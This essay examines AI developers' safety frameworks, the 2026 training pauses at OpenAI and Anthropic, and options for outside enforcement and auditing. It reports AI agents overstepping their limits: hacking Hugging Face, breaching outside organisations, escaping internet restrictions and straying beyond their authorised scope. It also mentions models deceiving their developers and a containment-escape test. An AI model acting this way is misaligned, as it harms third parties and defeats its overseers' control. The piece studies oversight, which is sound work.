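Anthropic did follow its policy when the cost was moderate. In May 2025 it turned on its third level of safeguards for some models, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, without being certain that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it could provide these safeguards "at reasonable costs". The policy also led it to develop better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

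The record includes some lapses, most of them small. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and did not design the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It said that theft by a few employees had little bearing on the threats in question. This may be correct, but a company that can redefine a safeguard shortly before it is due can make its commitment easier to meet.

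The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. In the first, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and it does not let others predict when a company will pause.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first do four things:

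- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment in public;
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's version is narrower than Karnofsky's escape clause, because a rival must have released a system, not just come close to building one. Fortune (2025) still reported criticism of OpenAI's clause. The condition about overall risk is the weakest, because it covers only the risk that OpenAI's own release would add. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unprotected model on the market creates a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack, and each further model adds 1 percentage point because most attackers already have what they need. Every company could then argue that its own release hardly matters, but ten more releases would double the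 chance of an attack.

The condition on safeguards prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but it would still let the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. The public acknowledgement would help outsiders judge the decision but would not help them predict it.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. After examining which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows, they concluded that it guarantees no mitigation. Requiring a guarantee is a strict standard, since a company will usually follow a framework it has published. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, only makes recommendations.

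### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary, that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

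Other pauses followed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

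The main pauses and withheld releases at the two companies were:

| What stopped | What prompted it | Published trigger | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some work on Astra, from 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | The Critical threshold | OpenAI | Moving the work to more secure systems |
| Training for deployment, August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra | None cited | OpenAI | Resumed after two weeks |
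| Largest planned training run, August | The same | None cited | OpenAI | Restarted on 28 August |
| Riskier training environments, summer | Came after the breaches during Anthropic's tests | None cited | Anthropic | Resumed after several weeks |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | None cited | OpenAI | To resume once OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
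| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | General wording only | OpenAI | Still held back on 18 November |

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traces it to the training run on 20 September. The Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. A published trigger for pausing would at least have made clear which event counted.

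### Written thresholds and judgement after an event

The pause on Astra is the only one that clearly followed a written threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines Critical cyber capability fairly precisely. A model meets the definition, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused before it had decided that Astra met the definition, which is what a precautionary trigger requires when the evidence is unclear.

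OpenAI's framework defined the response much less precisely than the trigger. For a Critical model, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework left that standard to be written later. In July, a reader could not have worked out from the framework how long a halt would last or what would end it. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, but only a small group of testers could use its full cyber abilities. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new safeguards met the standard, which OpenAI itself had to write.

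In most of the other cases, the companies stopped because something had gone wrong. These incidents involved what agents did on their own during tests and training, whereas the companies' thresholds mainly described what a model would be able to do, such as help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI had listed related problems, such as models undermining their safeguards, but only as research topics, because it did not yet know how to measure them rigorously. A company that paused only when a model reached a published threshold might have continued training.

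Anthropic paused some of its training within months of dropping its general promise to do so. This is good evidence for case-by-case judgement because it shows that a company can be cautious without a commitment. However, the August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' work. The attacks had also become public, so the companies had reasons besides safety to be seen to act. The pauses don't show what either company would do if a warning were private and responding to it required a year-long pause.

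The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned product because of internal tests. The framework lists reliably following instructions as one claim the company could make to argue that a model is safe, but it sets no passing score. A customer who had planned to use the model in October therefore had no published threshold to help predict the decision.

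Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on how long teams would have to wait in August for their training runs to meet the new requirements: "As long as it takes to get there." Ending a pause when work meets a requirement is safer than ending it on a fixed date, but OpenAI introduced these requirements after the attack, so they helped its own staff plan more than they helped anyone outside the company.

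*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should behave as if they had written their triggers years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share their developers' aims. Systems have since done such things, at least in experiments, and the post concludes that companies should pause. Hindsight weakens this argument, since anyone can now pick conditions that have already been met and claim that people would have chosen them. But the post describes a real danger, that people get used to each warning sign as it arrives. That is a reason to write triggers down early and keep the old versions public.

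OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their rules as their models came closer to the thresholds. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the levels in it. Some revision is inevitable, because a company learns most about a threshold when its models are close to it. Outsiders can ask whether the company published the change before it saw the test results, whether the change made the rule stricter, and whether anyone outside the company had to approve it. OpenAI said it was making its safeguards tougher. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause but strengthened its duty to report.

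### What outside enforcement could add

In every case in the table, the company that would bear the cost of the pause decided whether to pause and when to resume. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

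An auditor without legal powers could still help, depending on why companies don't pause. Suppose that two companies must each decide whether to pause, and that one of them values the outcomes as follows, counting both its profits and its concern for safety. The figures are invented:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 8 | 0 |
| Company continues | 6 | 4 |

The company wants both to pause, but is afraid of pausing alone. If q is the probability that its rival will pause, pausing is worth 8q and continuing is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), so it should pause if q is more than two-thirds. A company that puts q at a half will continue. If an auditor's report on the rival raises q to 0.8, it will pause without being threatened. Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors would work in this situation, because they depend on knowing what the competitors are doing.

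Suppose instead that continuing while the rival pauses is worth 10, because the company could capture the whole market. Continuing is then better whatever the rival does, and even a perfect audit would not change the company's choice. A penalty of more than 4 for continuing would make pausing better in both columns. Companies say that they would slow down if others did, which suggests the first situation, but a company in the second also has good reason to say this. The accord would help only in the first situation, and only among companies that let an auditor see what they are doing.

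Auditors and citizens can check a deadline more easily than a general standard. Anthropic now recommends such a standard, a "strong argument" for safety, instead of fixed lists of safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the roughly yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Audits become less informative as companies replace exact promises with general ones.

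Legal duties would add a penalty for breaking some promises, but perhaps not the most ambitious ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers statutory duties, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. This separation is sensible for a company, since a lawyer would advise it not to turn an aspiration into a legal obligation. To make a promise to pause enforceable, a government would have to write the promise into law.

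Requiring a safety case before training continues would put the burden of proof on the developer, so training would stop when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's biological tests showed neither low risk nor high risk. With those results, training could continue under a capability threshold but not under this rule. Anthropic did add safeguards in that situation, but the rule would also require a less careful company to act.

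In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and from there to public release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, but it still judges its own safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

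An independent body with the power to reject a safety case would remove that conflict of interest, although it would still be hard to predict what the body would consider "safe enough". The body could make part of the standard exact by adopting a test OpenAI already runs, in which teams of its strongest models try to break out of the systems that contain them during training and reach the live internet. It could run this test for a fixed number of hours before each major training run and refuse permission if any attempt succeeded. The company would know the test in advance and could prepare for it. The body would block some runs over escapes that would have done no harm, and models might still find a way out that nobody had tried.
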